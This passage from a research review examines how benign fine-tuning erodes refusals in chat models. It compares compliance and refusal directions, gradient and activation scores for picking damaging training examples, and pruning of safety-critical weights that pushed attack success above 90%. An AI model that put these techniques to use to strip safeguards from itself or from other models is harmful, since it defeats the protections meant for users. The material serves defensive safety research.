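| Error *d* | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, −1) |
| Overlap along *r* | 0.27 | 0 |
| Remainder | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| Total overlap | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Direct change in refusal projection | −0.03 | 0 |

Training on example A reduces the refusal component, while training on example B has no direct effect on it. Normalising the gradients wouldn't distinguish the two examples, because both errors have length 1. Examples can therefore have equal scores even when the mechanisms behind them differ.

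A safe anchor might separate examples A and B. Suppose the error for a refusal of the same harmful prompt is (−0.1, −0.3). Subtracting it from the harmful answer's error leaves (1.0, 0), so the two-anchor score is 0.30 for example A and 0 for example B. The subtraction removes the component at right angles to *r* because it is the same for the refusal and the harmful answer. Real refusals and harmful answers also differ in length, wording and format, and subtraction would leave those differences in the score.

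Example B could still weaken refusals even if its share along *r* is small, because the split describes only the immediate effect of one layer on one chosen direction. A later layer might turn the change into one along *r*, as Wollschläger and colleagues' perpendicular directions suggest. If refusal depends on several directions, the remainder could also affect one of the others. Or the change might simply make a competing opening such as "1." more likely.

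None of the studies discussed here measures what share of gradient overlap lies along the refusal direction. *RefusalGuard* comes closest. It measures how much of the training-induced change in activations lay within a refusal subspace, and found that this part rose from 0.12 to 0.46 of the change's total length. But it doesn't compare the gradients of harmless and harmful examples.

Measuring the share of the gradient overlap that lies along the refusal direction $r$ wouldn't take much more computation than the similarity score itself. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, a researcher could multiply both examples' gradients by $r^\top$, take the inner product of the results, and subtract it from the full overlap to get the remainder. The researcher could then rank harmless examples by each part separately and fine-tune on the top of each list to see which part predicts lost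 refusals.

### What benign fine-tuning does to the two signals

In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured harmfulness and compliance separately, before and after benign fine-tuning. Their compliance direction is the average activation over a harmful answer minus the average over a refusal, for the same 100 harmful requests. This keeps the topic constant, unlike the refusal direction, which compares harmful requests with harmless ones. The two anchors used by He and colleagues also share the same requests, so the compliance direction is roughly the activation counterpart of their gradient score.

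In this study, Zhang and colleagues found the harmfulness direction by comparing activations for harmless and harmful requests at the last token of the prompt. In the middle layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it was almost at right angles to the compliance direction. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models the harmful requests in DirectHarm4, another safety test. From the middle layers onwards, the fine-tuned model's activations lay much further along the compliance direction than the original model's, but only slightly closer to the harmless side of the harmfulness direction.

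In a plot of the activations, harmful and harmless requests still formed separate groups after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model can still recognise harm and that refusals weaken because it has become more compliant. The separation is good evidence that the activations still contain information about harmfulness, but it doesn't show that later layers use that information as before. There was also a small shift towards the harmless side, so the model's judgement may have changed somewhat.

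Guo and colleagues' output-based measurements support the same conclusion. They converted the activations in each layer into token scores and found that, after benign fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and ended up higher. If this is right, measuring only the refusal component could miss much of the damage.

### Selecting examples by compliance

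Zhang and colleagues used the compliance direction to predict which harmless examples would weaken a model's refusals. To choose a layer, they projected harmful answers and refusals onto the compliance direction in each layer and calculated what fraction of the variation in the projections came from the difference between the two groups. A value near 1 means the layer separates compliance from refusal cleanly. The best layer was 14 in both Llama models and 19 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

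They scored each training example by how much further its answer lay along the unit compliance direction *v* than the model's own answer to the same request:

$$s = \big(\bar h(y_{\text{train}}) - \bar h(y_{\text{model}})\big)\cdot v$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation over the tokens of an answer. An example should score zero if its answer is the one the model would have written, which makes sense because training on it would change little.

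Generating an answer to every request takes too long, however, so Zhang and colleagues replaced $\bar h(y_{\text{model}})$ with the activation at the last token of the prompt. The score then depends only on the prompt and the training answer, so an answer the model would have given anyway can score highly. They checked the approximation by comparing average scores with GPT-4's ratings of compliance across several datasets, and found correlations above 0.9. But those datasets contained deliberate acceptances and refusals, including stock phrases such as "Sure! Allow me to". The check shows that the score separates refusing from complying, which is easier than ranking ordinary helpful answers.

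In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used LoRA to train three models on the 1,000 highest-scoring or 1,000 lowest-scoring examples from Alpaca or Dolly. For comparison, they also selected examples with the two-anchor gradient score and with Llama Guard 3, a classifier that reads the request and answer. The table gives attack success rates on DirectHarm4. Before fine-tuning, these rates were between 9.5% and 12.8%.

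| Model and data | Random | Classifier, highest | Gradient, highest | DataShield, highest | Gradient, lowest | DataShield, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 36.8% | 43.8% | 51.3% | 63.8% | 30.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 37.0% | 82.5% | 79.3% | 91.0% | 55.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 26.3% | 40.3% | 28.5% | 47.0% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 21.5% | 40.8% | 75.8% | 84.8% | 31.5% | 3.3% |
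| Qwen 2.5, Alpaca | 26.3% | 44.3% | 37.3% | 45.5% | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, Dolly | 26.8% | 80.0% | 72.5% | 83.5% | 46.5% | 10.2% |

DataShield found more damaging examples than gradient matching in all six comparisons, by 8 to 19 percentage points. It was also much better at finding safe ones. On Dolly, the examples with the lowest gradient scores did more damage than random examples in all three models. This now looks like a real weakness of the score, since the same pattern appeared in He and colleagues' results, where it could have been noise. DataShield ranked 10,000 Alpaca examples in half an hour, compared with 3.5 hours for gradient matching.

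Some of these examples may be less benign than their label suggests. The text classifier picked more damaging examples than the gradient score in four of the six comparisons, even though it uses no information about the model being trained. One of DataShield's top-ranked Dolly examples explains how to fake a fever to skip school. A model might hedge or refuse such a request, so training on the answer could weaken refusals directly. However, the text classifier, Llama Guard 3, also judged the final responses, which may have biased the comparisons in favour of the examples it had selected.

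The high-scoring Dolly examples tended to have longer answers and to come from open-ended categories such as brainstorming. The low-scoring ones were often classification tasks or questions about a supplied passage. Bach and colleagues, however, found that the most damaging Dolly examples for two of the same models tended to have short answers. Answer length alone is therefore an unreliable guide to how much an example will weaken refusals.

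Fine-tuning on the low-scoring examples usually made models safer. The models may have learned to refuse more often or to answer too briefly to be harmful, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how well these models performed on ordinary tasks. They also compared the fine-tuned models' output probabilities on harmful requests with the original model's. High-scoring examples changed the probabilities most over the first few tokens, while low-scoring ones changed them little. This fits the evidence for shallow alignment, but we would also expect it if the score detected differences in how answers begin.

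Some of the published numbers seem to be wrong. For SEAL, another selection method, the results for the highest- and lowest-scoring examples are almost identical. In a separate experiment that removed the riskiest 20% of each dataset, the same figures appear under different models and methods. DataShield had the lowest attack success rates in that experiment, but the duplicated figures make the comparison hard to trust.

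Even if the results hold up, the compliance direction may capture more than compliance, because harmful answers and refusals also differ in length and layout. Zhang and colleagues also did not hold the compliance projection fixed during training, as *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) does for the refusal direction.

### Evidence from models that take speech

Models that accept spoken requests allow a cleaner test of which signal changes. They use an audio encoder to turn sound into vectors, and developers usually freeze this encoder during fine-tuning. When the encoder is frozen, any loss of refusals must come from the parts of the model that process those vectors. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* examined two such models, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, each of which uses a 28-layer language model from the Qwen2.5 family.

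The researchers computed a refusal direction from 520 spoken AdvBench requests by subtracting the average activation for requests the model answered from the average for those it refused. They then trained each model with LoRA on spoken factual questions whose wording was closest to that of harmful requests. In both original models, the projection onto the refusal direction rose sharply in layers 20 to 26, but fine-tuning on speech suppressed that rise.

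In Audio Flamingo 3, training on the closest quarter of the questions reduced the projection in layer 26 from about 186 to 34 and raised the attack success rate from 7.7% to 20.2%. Training on the closest three-quarters reduced the projection to 8 and raised the attack success rate to 32.1%. Training on written transcripts of the same questions largely preserved the projection, and transcripts of the closest quarter lowered the attack success rate to 2.1%. Audio Flamingo 3 compresses the encoder's output before passing it on, and the researchers suggest that this leaves its representations of speech far from those of the written text on which it learned to refuse. In the formula for the refusal projection, written questions and spoken harmful requests might then have low activation similarity, so training on one would barely affect the other.

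Qwen2.5-Omni passes the encoder's output on without compressing it, and training on either speech or text suppressed its refusal projection. Training on the closest quarter of the questions raised the attack success rate from 0.2% to 9.4% with speech and 16.4% with text. The paper describes the suppression as deeper for text, but at layer 26 it reports that the projection fell from 310 to about 42 for text and 37 for speech. The direction is also unreliable in this model. Qwen2.5-Omni refused 519 of the 520 requests, so one side of the comparison is a single request, and the direction may largely reflect that request's peculiarities.

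The kind of similarity that predicted damage also varied between models. Kimi-Audio, a third model, reached an attack success rate of 87.1% after training on the quarter of the questions worded most like harmful requests, compared with 5.4% for a random quarter. For Qwen2.5-Omni, questions that sounded like the harmful requests did more damage than those with similar wording. But one speech synthesiser produced all the harmful recordings, so similarity in sound may partly mean similarity to a synthetic voice. Adding café noise to Kimi-Audio's training questions without changing their words cut its rate from 87.1% to 1.0%.

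The paper argues that these models still detect harm but have stopped refusing. Freezing the encoder doesn't prove this, because the language model could still process the encoder's output differently. Better evidence is that a system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests cut attack success rates on AdvBench to between 0% and 0.6%, even in the most damaged versions tested. The paper also says that fine-tuning destroys both detection and refusal in text models, but this conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' measurements.

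The refusal projection poorly predicts how often a model still refuses. In Qwen2.5-Omni it fell by almost 90% after training on speech, yet the model gave harmful answers to fewer than one request in ten. In Audio Flamingo 3 it fell by as much as 96%, and about two-thirds of the responses to harmful requests were still harmless. Either refusal also depends on other directions, or the models need only a small part of the original signal to refuse.

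## Measurements in the weights: safety-critical parameters and layers

The most literal explanation of overlap scores is that damaging examples have large gradients on the weights that produce refusals. This requires that such weights exist and that harmless training changes them. Researchers have found small sets of weights that refusals depend on by setting weights to zero and testing what the model loses. But freezing weights during fine-tuning has had mixed results in protecting refusals, and comparisons of whole weight updates suggest that harmful and useful training mostly change a model along the same directions.

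### Weights that only refusals need

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama-2 chat models that matter for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. They gave each weight an importance score:

$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\,W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

A weight's score is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight became zero, averaged over a dataset. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.4 scores 0.2. The researchers computed the scores separately on the model's refusals of 420 AdvBench requests and on ordinary Alpaca examples. In each row of each weight matrix, they took the weights that scored highest for refusals and discarded any that also scored highly for Alpaca.

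Removing less than 3% of the weights in this way raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, as judged by keyword matching. Average accuracy on six language tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model. When Wei and colleagues skipped the step that discards shared weights, refusals also disappeared, but accuracy fell to about 35%. The weights that matter most for refusals seem to matter for many other abilities too. The 3% figure covers only the weights specific to refusals, which may be a small part of all the weights that produce them.

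The researchers did the same with directions in each layer's output. They found the directions the model uses most when writing refusals, and kept only the part at right angles to the directions it uses for ordinary tasks. Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions was enough to break the model's refusals. In one case the attack success rate reached 71% without any deliberate attack, while accuracy stayed at 58%. Removing just the most important refusal direction, without separating it from ordinary tasks, cut accuracy to 38%.

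### Freezing the important weights

If benign fine-tuning weakens refusals by overwriting these weights, freezing them should protect the model. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. The table gives attack success rates.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
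| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples removed nearly all refusals, even with two-thirds of the weights frozen. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. Fine-tuning could also change the inputs to the frozen weights. Suppose a frozen weight of 2 multiplies an activation of 1 to produce part of the refusal signal. If training an earlier layer lowers the activation to 0.2, that part of the signal drops from 2 to 0.4.

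This is the most direct evidence against the idea that harmless data must change safety-critical weights to do damage. But the training was unusually destructive. He et al. measured an attack success rate of only 13.0% after training the same model on 100 random Alpaca examples, though they used a stricter judge. Freezing the safety-critical weights might protect more in a gentler run, as the results for ten examples suggest. That improvement is hard to interpret without a comparison that froze the same number of random weights, because training fewer weights could also reduce the damage.

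### Weights for writing harmful answers

The harmful anchor's gradient may depend on the weights that help a model write harmful answers as well as on those that make it refuse. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for the first kind. They collected answers to AdvBench requests from jailbroken versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two larger Qwen models. They then used a similar importance score, but kept its sign so that they could select only weights whose removal would make harmful answers less likely. They again discarded weights important for Alpaca.

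Removing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion) sharply reduced harmful answers. The pruned models went back to refusing even when their response began with the start of a harmful answer. When Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusals, the models often produced incoherent text in response to harmful requests. The pruned models kept most of their other abilities but refused more harmless requests, including questions about personal finance. Removing random weights of similar size, or the weights ranked just below the selected ones, didn't have the same effect.

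Weights selected using one kind of harm, such as malware, also mattered for other kinds, such as hate speech. This may help explain why a harmful anchor of ten examples about illegal activities can identify data that weakens refusals of many kinds of request. However, the weights for writing harmful answers barely overlapped with those for refusing, and the researchers could impair either ability without impairing the other. A harmless example could therefore match a harmful answer's gradient through weights that have little to do with refusal.

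Safety training seems to create the separation between harmful answers and ordinary abilities. Orgad and colleagues tested successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released intermediate checkpoints. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning reduced harmful answers mainly by making the model refuse, and the effect disappeared when the researchers disabled refusals. After direct preference optimisation, pruning also damaged the model's ability to write harmful answers.

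The selected weights are necessary for many harmful answers but not sufficient, since a model that kept only those weights would not work at all. They are also replaceable, because fine-tuning the pruned models on harmful examples largely restored their harmful answers.

### Where gradients of harmful requests agree

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a method for detecting harmful requests, provides the closest early link between gradient similarity and safety-critical parameters. It paired each request with the answer "Sure", computed the loss gradient in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and split the gradient matrices into about 2.5 million rows and columns. A row or column counted as safety-critical if its cosine similarity to the average harmful gradient was, on average, more than 1 higher for two harmful requests than for two harmless ones. About 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns qualified.

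To classify a new request, Xie and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between its gradient and the harmful gradients, averaged over these slices. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. On ToxicChat, a set of real user requests, the selected slices scored 0.755 and the whole gradient 0.633. So the useful signal is concentrated in part of the network, and including the other weights adds noise.

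The signal also depends on safety training. On XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, the score was 0.936 for the chat model and 0.574 for its pre-trained version, compared with about 0.44 for random guessing. This makes sense because "Sure" requires a large correction only if the model was going to refuse.

But similar gradients on these slices seem to show that the model treats a request as harmful, whether training would weaken or strengthen its refusals. Pairing the requests with "I'm sorry" scored 0.914, almost as high as pairing them with "Sure", although training on those two answers should have opposite effects. Pairing them with "I" scored only 0.687, perhaps because Llama-2 already starts most refusals with that word, so training on it after a harmful request would change the model little.

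Xie and colleagues call the slices safety-critical, but they chose them because their gradients agreed and didn't test whether changing them affects refusals. Using only two harmful requests also inflates the agreement, because each gradient is compared with an average that includes it. Two gradients of equal length at right angles to each other would each have a cosine of 0.71 with their average.

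### Safety layers

Other researchers locate safety in whole layers. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small group of neighbouring layers in the middle of the network crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. To find the group's boundaries, the researchers strengthened or weakened the weights of different layers and counted how many harmless requests the model wrongly refused. Freezing these layers during fine-tuning preserved much of the model's safety without hurting its performance on the new task. Zhao et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, also preserved safety during fine-tuning by first separating the neurons used for safety from those for general abilities.

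These results seem to conflict with the failure of freezing in Llama-2. This may be because freezing a block of layers keeps every calculation inside the block intact, while scattered frozen weights share their matrices with weights that training can still change. The training runs may also have differed in severity. The protection from freezing layers doesn't prove that the damage would have happened in those layers, because freezing them also limits how the rest of the model can adapt.

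Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, used a safety-sensitive layer to find damaging harmless data. Their method, LARF, has three steps:

1. Multiply the weights of one layer at a time by 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 or 1.2, and count refusals on a set of harmless requests that the model tends to refuse. Choose the layer where strengthening the weights adds the most refusals relative to weakening them.
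2. Record that layer's output at the last token of harmful answers and of refusals to the same requests, and average each group.
3. Score each harmless example by its cosine similarity to the harmful average minus its cosine similarity to the refusal average.

The method selected layer 13 in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and layer 18 in Qwen 2.5. In Llama 3, ranking Alpaca examples by layer 13's output found more damaging examples than using any other layer tested. The table gives attack success rates on DirectHarm4 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples chosen by each method.

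| Model and data | Random | Two-anchor gradient | GradSafe | LARF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 25.0% | 49.0% | 28.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 55.3% | 74.5% | 75.0% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 22.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 54.0% | 67.3% | 59.5% | 84.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, Alpaca | 27.5% | 44.5% | 26.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, Dolly | 50.5% | 60.5% | 66.5% | 83.8% |

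LARF did at least as well as the other methods on this test, though GradSafe selected more damaging Dolly examples for Llama 3 on the other two tests. For Llama 3.1 on Alpaca, the data selected by the gradient score did less damage than random data on all three tests. In their DataShield experiments, Zhang and colleagues also found almost no advantage over random data for that combination. Gradient overlap is therefore less dependable than the original experiments on Llama-2 suggested.

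Removing the examples that LARF flagged had a smaller effect. After Llama 3 was trained on code, the attack success rate was 22.0% with those examples removed, compared with 28.0% for a random selection. For medical questions and maths, the difference was less than one percentage point.

LARF uses the weights only to choose a layer, and its score is close to a projection onto the compliance direction. The evidence for that layer is fairly strong, because DataShield picked layers 14 and 19 in the same model families using a different method. LARF reads the activations after the chosen layer, so the two methods may use the same activations but number the layers differently. But being able to identify damaging examples from a layer's activations doesn't show that fine-tuning does its damage in that layer's weights.

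Other measurements suggest that later layers matter. Reddy and colleagues filtered data successfully using gradients from only the last four layers, and Bach and colleagues found their weak signs of reversion only in the last layer. In the speech models, the refusal projection rose mainly in layers 20 to 26 of 28. Guo and colleagues' transplants also suggest a role for late layers. A model may distinguish harmful requests in its middle layers and use that distinction to produce a refusal in later ones. If so, changing the weights in either place could affect refusals.

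The methods also differ in what they can detect. Li and colleagues tested only layers from the eleventh onwards, one at a time. Any change to a middle layer also changes the input to every later layer. Reddy and colleagues showed that late-layer gradients are sufficient for filtering, but not that middle-layer gradients are less informative.

### Comparing weight updates

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) provides the most extensive evidence against the idea that safety is localised in a model's weights. Several defences against harmful fine-tuning assume that the difference between the weights of a chat model and its base model reveals a "safety subspace", a limited set of directions that encode safety. The researchers tested this assumption in five Llama and Qwen models with about one to seven billion weights.

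For each weight matrix, they ranked the output directions of this difference, the alignment update, by how much of the update lay along them. They then fine-tuned the chat models on maths problems or on harmful answers and measured how much of each new update Δ lay in the top *k* directions. This is the retained-energy ratio:

$$\mathcal{E}_k(\Delta) = \frac{\lVert P_k\Delta\rVert_F^2}{\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2}$$

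Here $P_k$ keeps only the part of an update that lies in those directions, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For an update of (3, 4) and a subspace spanned by the first axis, the ratio is 9/25, or 0.36. Harmful updates had no more of their energy in the top alignment directions than useful ones did, and both had about as much there as in randomly chosen directions.

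The top directions nevertheless had a larger effect on behaviour. The table shows the results when Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of each update that lay in a quarter of the alignment directions. It lists GSM8K accuracy after maths training, and harm scores from 1 to 5, assigned by GPT-4o-mini, after harmful training.

| Model | Accuracy: before | Top quarter | Random quarter | Whole update | Harm: before | Top quarter | Random quarter | Whole update |
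|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 21% | 16% | 36% | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 4.07 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 24% | 23% | 30% | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 3.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47% | 53% | 50% | 61% | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 2.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 61% | 64% | 63% | 72% | 1.47 | 1.71 | 1.55 | 2.16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% | 74% | 75% | 81% | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 2.12 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike. This describes the smaller models well, but it fits the two largest less well. In Llama 2 7B, the top quarter produced 36% of the full rise in harm, compared with 10% for a random quarter, but its advantage in accuracy was only one percentage point. In Qwen 2.5 7B, it had no advantage in accuracy. Maths training improved these models only modestly, so small differences in accuracy are hard to detect, but the figures are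 consistent with some connection between these directions and safety.

In a second experiment, the researchers tried to filter out harmfulness by removing the part of the update that lay in the top alignment directions. They had trained the models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers. Removing those directions lowered harmfulness and maths accuracy together. It lowered accuracy more than removing random directions did, but didn't lower harmfulness any faster. If the top directions were specific to safety, harmfulness should have fallen more steeply than accuracy.

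### Overlap between useful and harmful updates

A safety subspace might still exist somewhere else, so Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates with each other. For each of two updates, they took the smallest set of directions that accounted for a chosen share of its energy. If $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are matrices whose columns are those directions, and $k_V$ and $k_W$ are the numbers of directions, the subspace overlap is

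$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)}$$

The overlap between two sets of directions is 0 if the sets are at right angles and 1 if they span the same space. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5. Two random planes in a 100-dimensional space have an average overlap of 0.02.

Every pair of updates overlapped more than chance would predict. The useful and harmful updates overlapped most, except in models that the researchers had safety-tuned themselves, where the useful and safety updates did. The alignment and harmful updates were never the closest pair in any layer of any model. If safety had its own subspace, they should have been, since the harmful update undoes what the alignment update did. The results also held for a model trained with direct preference optimisation.

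Some of the overlap between useful and harmful updates may come from how the researchers produced them. Both started from the same chat model and used the same training settings, while the alignment update came from the developers' much longer and more varied training. But this can't fully explain the results for the safety-tuned models, whose useful and harmful updates also shared a starting point but were not the closest pair.

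### What the counter-evidence rules out

These experiments count against defences that treat the main directions of an alignment update as a safety subspace. They don't rule out safety-critical parameters, and Ponkshe and colleagues limit their claim to linear subspaces. If refusals depended on one weight in each row of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each in a different column, those weights would make up only 0.02% of the matrix. Together they would still write to all 4,096 output directions, so no smaller subspace could contain them.

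The conflict with Wei and colleagues' output directions is more direct, because those do form a linear subspace. But they derived the directions from the model's activations during refusals, then removed whatever ordinary tasks also used. The alignment update includes everything that chat training taught the model, and nobody removed the part that ordinary tasks use. The two studies agree that, before any such removal, the directions most important for safety are also important for general ability. These tests don't cover another possibility, subspaces based on Fisher information, which reflects how strongly the outputs react to a change in the weights.

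Subspace overlap can also miss differences that matter for refusals. Two sets of 100 directions that share 99 have an overlap of 0.99, even if the remaining direction controls refusal. The measure also loses the sign of an update because it squares its terms, so an update and its exact reverse have an overlap of 1, although one might strengthen refusals and the other weaken them. A gradient overlap score keeps the sign. If harmless and harmful training changed the weights in orthogonal directions, the inner product of their updates would be zero, so we would expect shared directions if harmless data can affect harmful answers at all.

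Pruning has a different limitation. The invented numbers below show how a step of gradient descent on harmless data would affect refusals through each of three weights.

| | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Gradient on refusals | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gradient on harmless data | −0.01 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Importance for refusals | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Importance for ordinary tasks | 0.005 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
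| Contribution to overlap with refusals | −0.004 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

A search for weights that matter only for refusals would select A. It would reject B because B also matters for ordinary tasks, and C because removing such a small weight changes little. Yet the harmless step raises the loss on refusals 30 times as much through B or C as through A. The pruning studies discard weights that matter for ordinary data, so they tend to exclude those where ordinary data has large gradients. Those weights may contribute most to the overlap score. Freezing the weights with the highest safety scores would protect A and B but leave C free to change.

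Individual examples can differ from the average, so a damaging example might still have an unusually large gradient on weights like A. A researcher could test this by computing the overlap score twice, once on the weights that pruning identifies and once on all the others, then fine-tuning on the top examples from each ranking. If the top examples from the second ranking were equally damaging, gradients on the weights that pruning identifies couldn't be the main reason the score predicts damage.

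## Tracking the weights through training: accumulated drift, curvature and reversion

A gradient overlap score computed at the starting weights describes one training step, but fine-tuning can take thousands. The score remains informative only if later steps keep pushing the weights in roughly the same direction. Researchers who followed the weights through training found that they drifted steadily towards the weights of models trained on harmful answers. This drift may be specific to harm, but it could also be a general return to the model's state before safety training, or a change that any training on questions and answers would cause.

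Small weight updates can add up if they keep pushing in the same direction. Suppose every step has length 1 and moves the weights by 0.05 along a harmful direction, in line with the average cosine that He and colleagues measured for lists. After 400 steps, the weights have moved 20 along that direction. If the 0.05 changed sign at random at each step, the total would typically be about 1. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) uses the term "erosion" for many weak effects that add up in this way. It contrasts erosion with "collision", a sudden loss of existing behaviour when training answers differ sharply from the model's predictions. Masking the strongest updates reduced collision but had little effect on erosion.

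### Steady drift and late collapse

To measure drift towards harm, Wang, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned copies of a chat model on 3,000 unsafe answers from one of two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. Subtracting the original weights from the new ones gave a danger direction:

$$V_{\text{danger}} = \theta_{\text{harmful}} - \theta_0$$

They built a safety direction the same way, using direct preference optimisation on a public set of safety preferences. They then checked the directions by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the original weights. Steering along either danger direction made Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat less safe. The safety direction made Qwen3 and Llama-3.1 safer, but it helped Llama-2, which was already very safe, only over a short range.

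Next, they trained the original models on harmless data and tracked how far the weights had moved along each direction by step *t*:

$$p(t) = \left\langle \theta_t-\theta_0,\ \frac{V}{\lVert V\rVert}\right\rangle$$

Qwen3 was fine-tuned for ten epochs on 5,000 Dolly examples in batches of eight, a total of 6,250 steps. The projection of its weight drift onto both danger directions rose throughout, while the projection onto the safety direction stayed near zero. A reward model scored the safety of its responses to harmful requests. As the danger projection rose from 0 to about 6, the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the score dropped below 1.

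The danger projections rose in all six combinations of the three models and two datasets. Safety fell slowly at first and then quickly in five of them, and more evenly in the sixth, Llama-3.1 on Alpaca. Training Qwen3 on 50,000 Alpaca examples instead of 3,000 increased the final projection from about 8 to 12 and lowered the final safety score from 3.8 to −0.3, though the larger dataset also meant more training steps.

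Wang and colleagues explain the late collapse using Peng and colleagues' idea of a safety basin, a region around the original weights where a model stays safe and outside which safety deteriorates rapidly. But always choosing the most probable next token, as they did, could produce a similar pattern without any such edge. Suppose the probability of opening with a refusal falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3, and a single compliant opening gains whatever the refusal loses. The model keeps refusing until the probability of refusal falls below 0.5, then switches abruptly to complying. If most requests start well above that point, a steady fall in probability would look like a slow decline followed by a collapse. Measuring the probability of refusal at each checkpoint would help distinguish these explanations.

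The timing also seems to conflict with Qi and colleagues' finding that most of the damage from SAMSum occurred within ten steps. In Wang and colleagues' runs, safety was most sensitive to further drift at checkpoints between steps 3,150 and 6,150, but they used LoRA with a very low learning rate to get smooth curves, so each step changed the weights much less. The training settings, as well as the number of steps, therefore determine how far ahead a first-step score has to predict.

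### What the danger direction contains

The danger direction may reflect much more than harm. Wang and colleagues created it with supervised fine-tuning, using the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes as in their harmless training runs, but the safety direction came from preference optimisation, which minimises a different loss. Any change that supervised fine-tuning usually makes, such as a move away from the chat model's style, could therefore look like drift towards danger but not towards safety. This is a serious concern because Ponkshe and colleagues found that useful and harmful weight updates overlap more than they would by chance.

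A direction built by supervised fine-tuning on refusals would be a useful control. If harmless training also moved the weights in that direction, much of the apparent drift towards danger would probably come from the training method.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) includes a similar control for emergent misalignment. The researchers trained four models on either dangerous answers about extreme sports or harmless answers to the same questions. Both kinds of training moved the models along the same main axis of internal change. In the Llama and Qwen models, the harmless answers caused 72% and 65% as much drift as the dangerous ones. But across all four models, misalignment rates were at most 0.46% after harmless training, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after dangerous training. A model can therefore drift far along this shared axis and still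 show almost no misalignment.

The size of the drift is also a poor guide to harm when the training data is harmful. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), the distance between a fine-tuned model's internal representations and those of the original model stayed at about 35 between steps 120 and 480, while the fine-tuned model's harmfulness score rose from 12 to 59.

### Scoring examples by their contribution to drift

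If drift towards danger weakens refusals, the examples that contribute most to it should do the most damage. Wang and colleagues tested this with a score called SQSD, for Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation. They calculate it in three steps:

1. Find how one gradient step on the example would change each matrix that LoRA adapts, and divide that change by its length.
2. Take its inner product with the danger direction and subtract its inner product with the safety direction.
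3. Add the results for all the matrices.

SQSD is closely related to the two-anchor gradient score. If the researchers had trained the harmful model for only one step of plain gradient descent, the danger direction would be the harmful anchor's gradient with its sign reversed. Apart from normalisation, the danger part of SQSD would then rank examples the same way as overlap with the harmful anchor. SQSD instead uses the accumulated effect of thousands of steps of harmful training.

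A first-order approximation gives another interpretation. If θ′ is the result of one step on example *z* with learning rate η, then

$$\langle \theta'-\theta_0,\ \theta_{\text{harmful}}-\theta_0\rangle \approx \eta\,[L(z;\theta_0)-L(z;\theta_{\text{harmful}})]$$

The right-hand side is positive when the harmful model gives the example's answer a higher probability than the original model does. The danger part of the score is therefore high for any answer that harmful training has made more likely, whatever the reason. If the approximation were accurate, comparing the two models' losses on each example would give much the same information without computing gradients.

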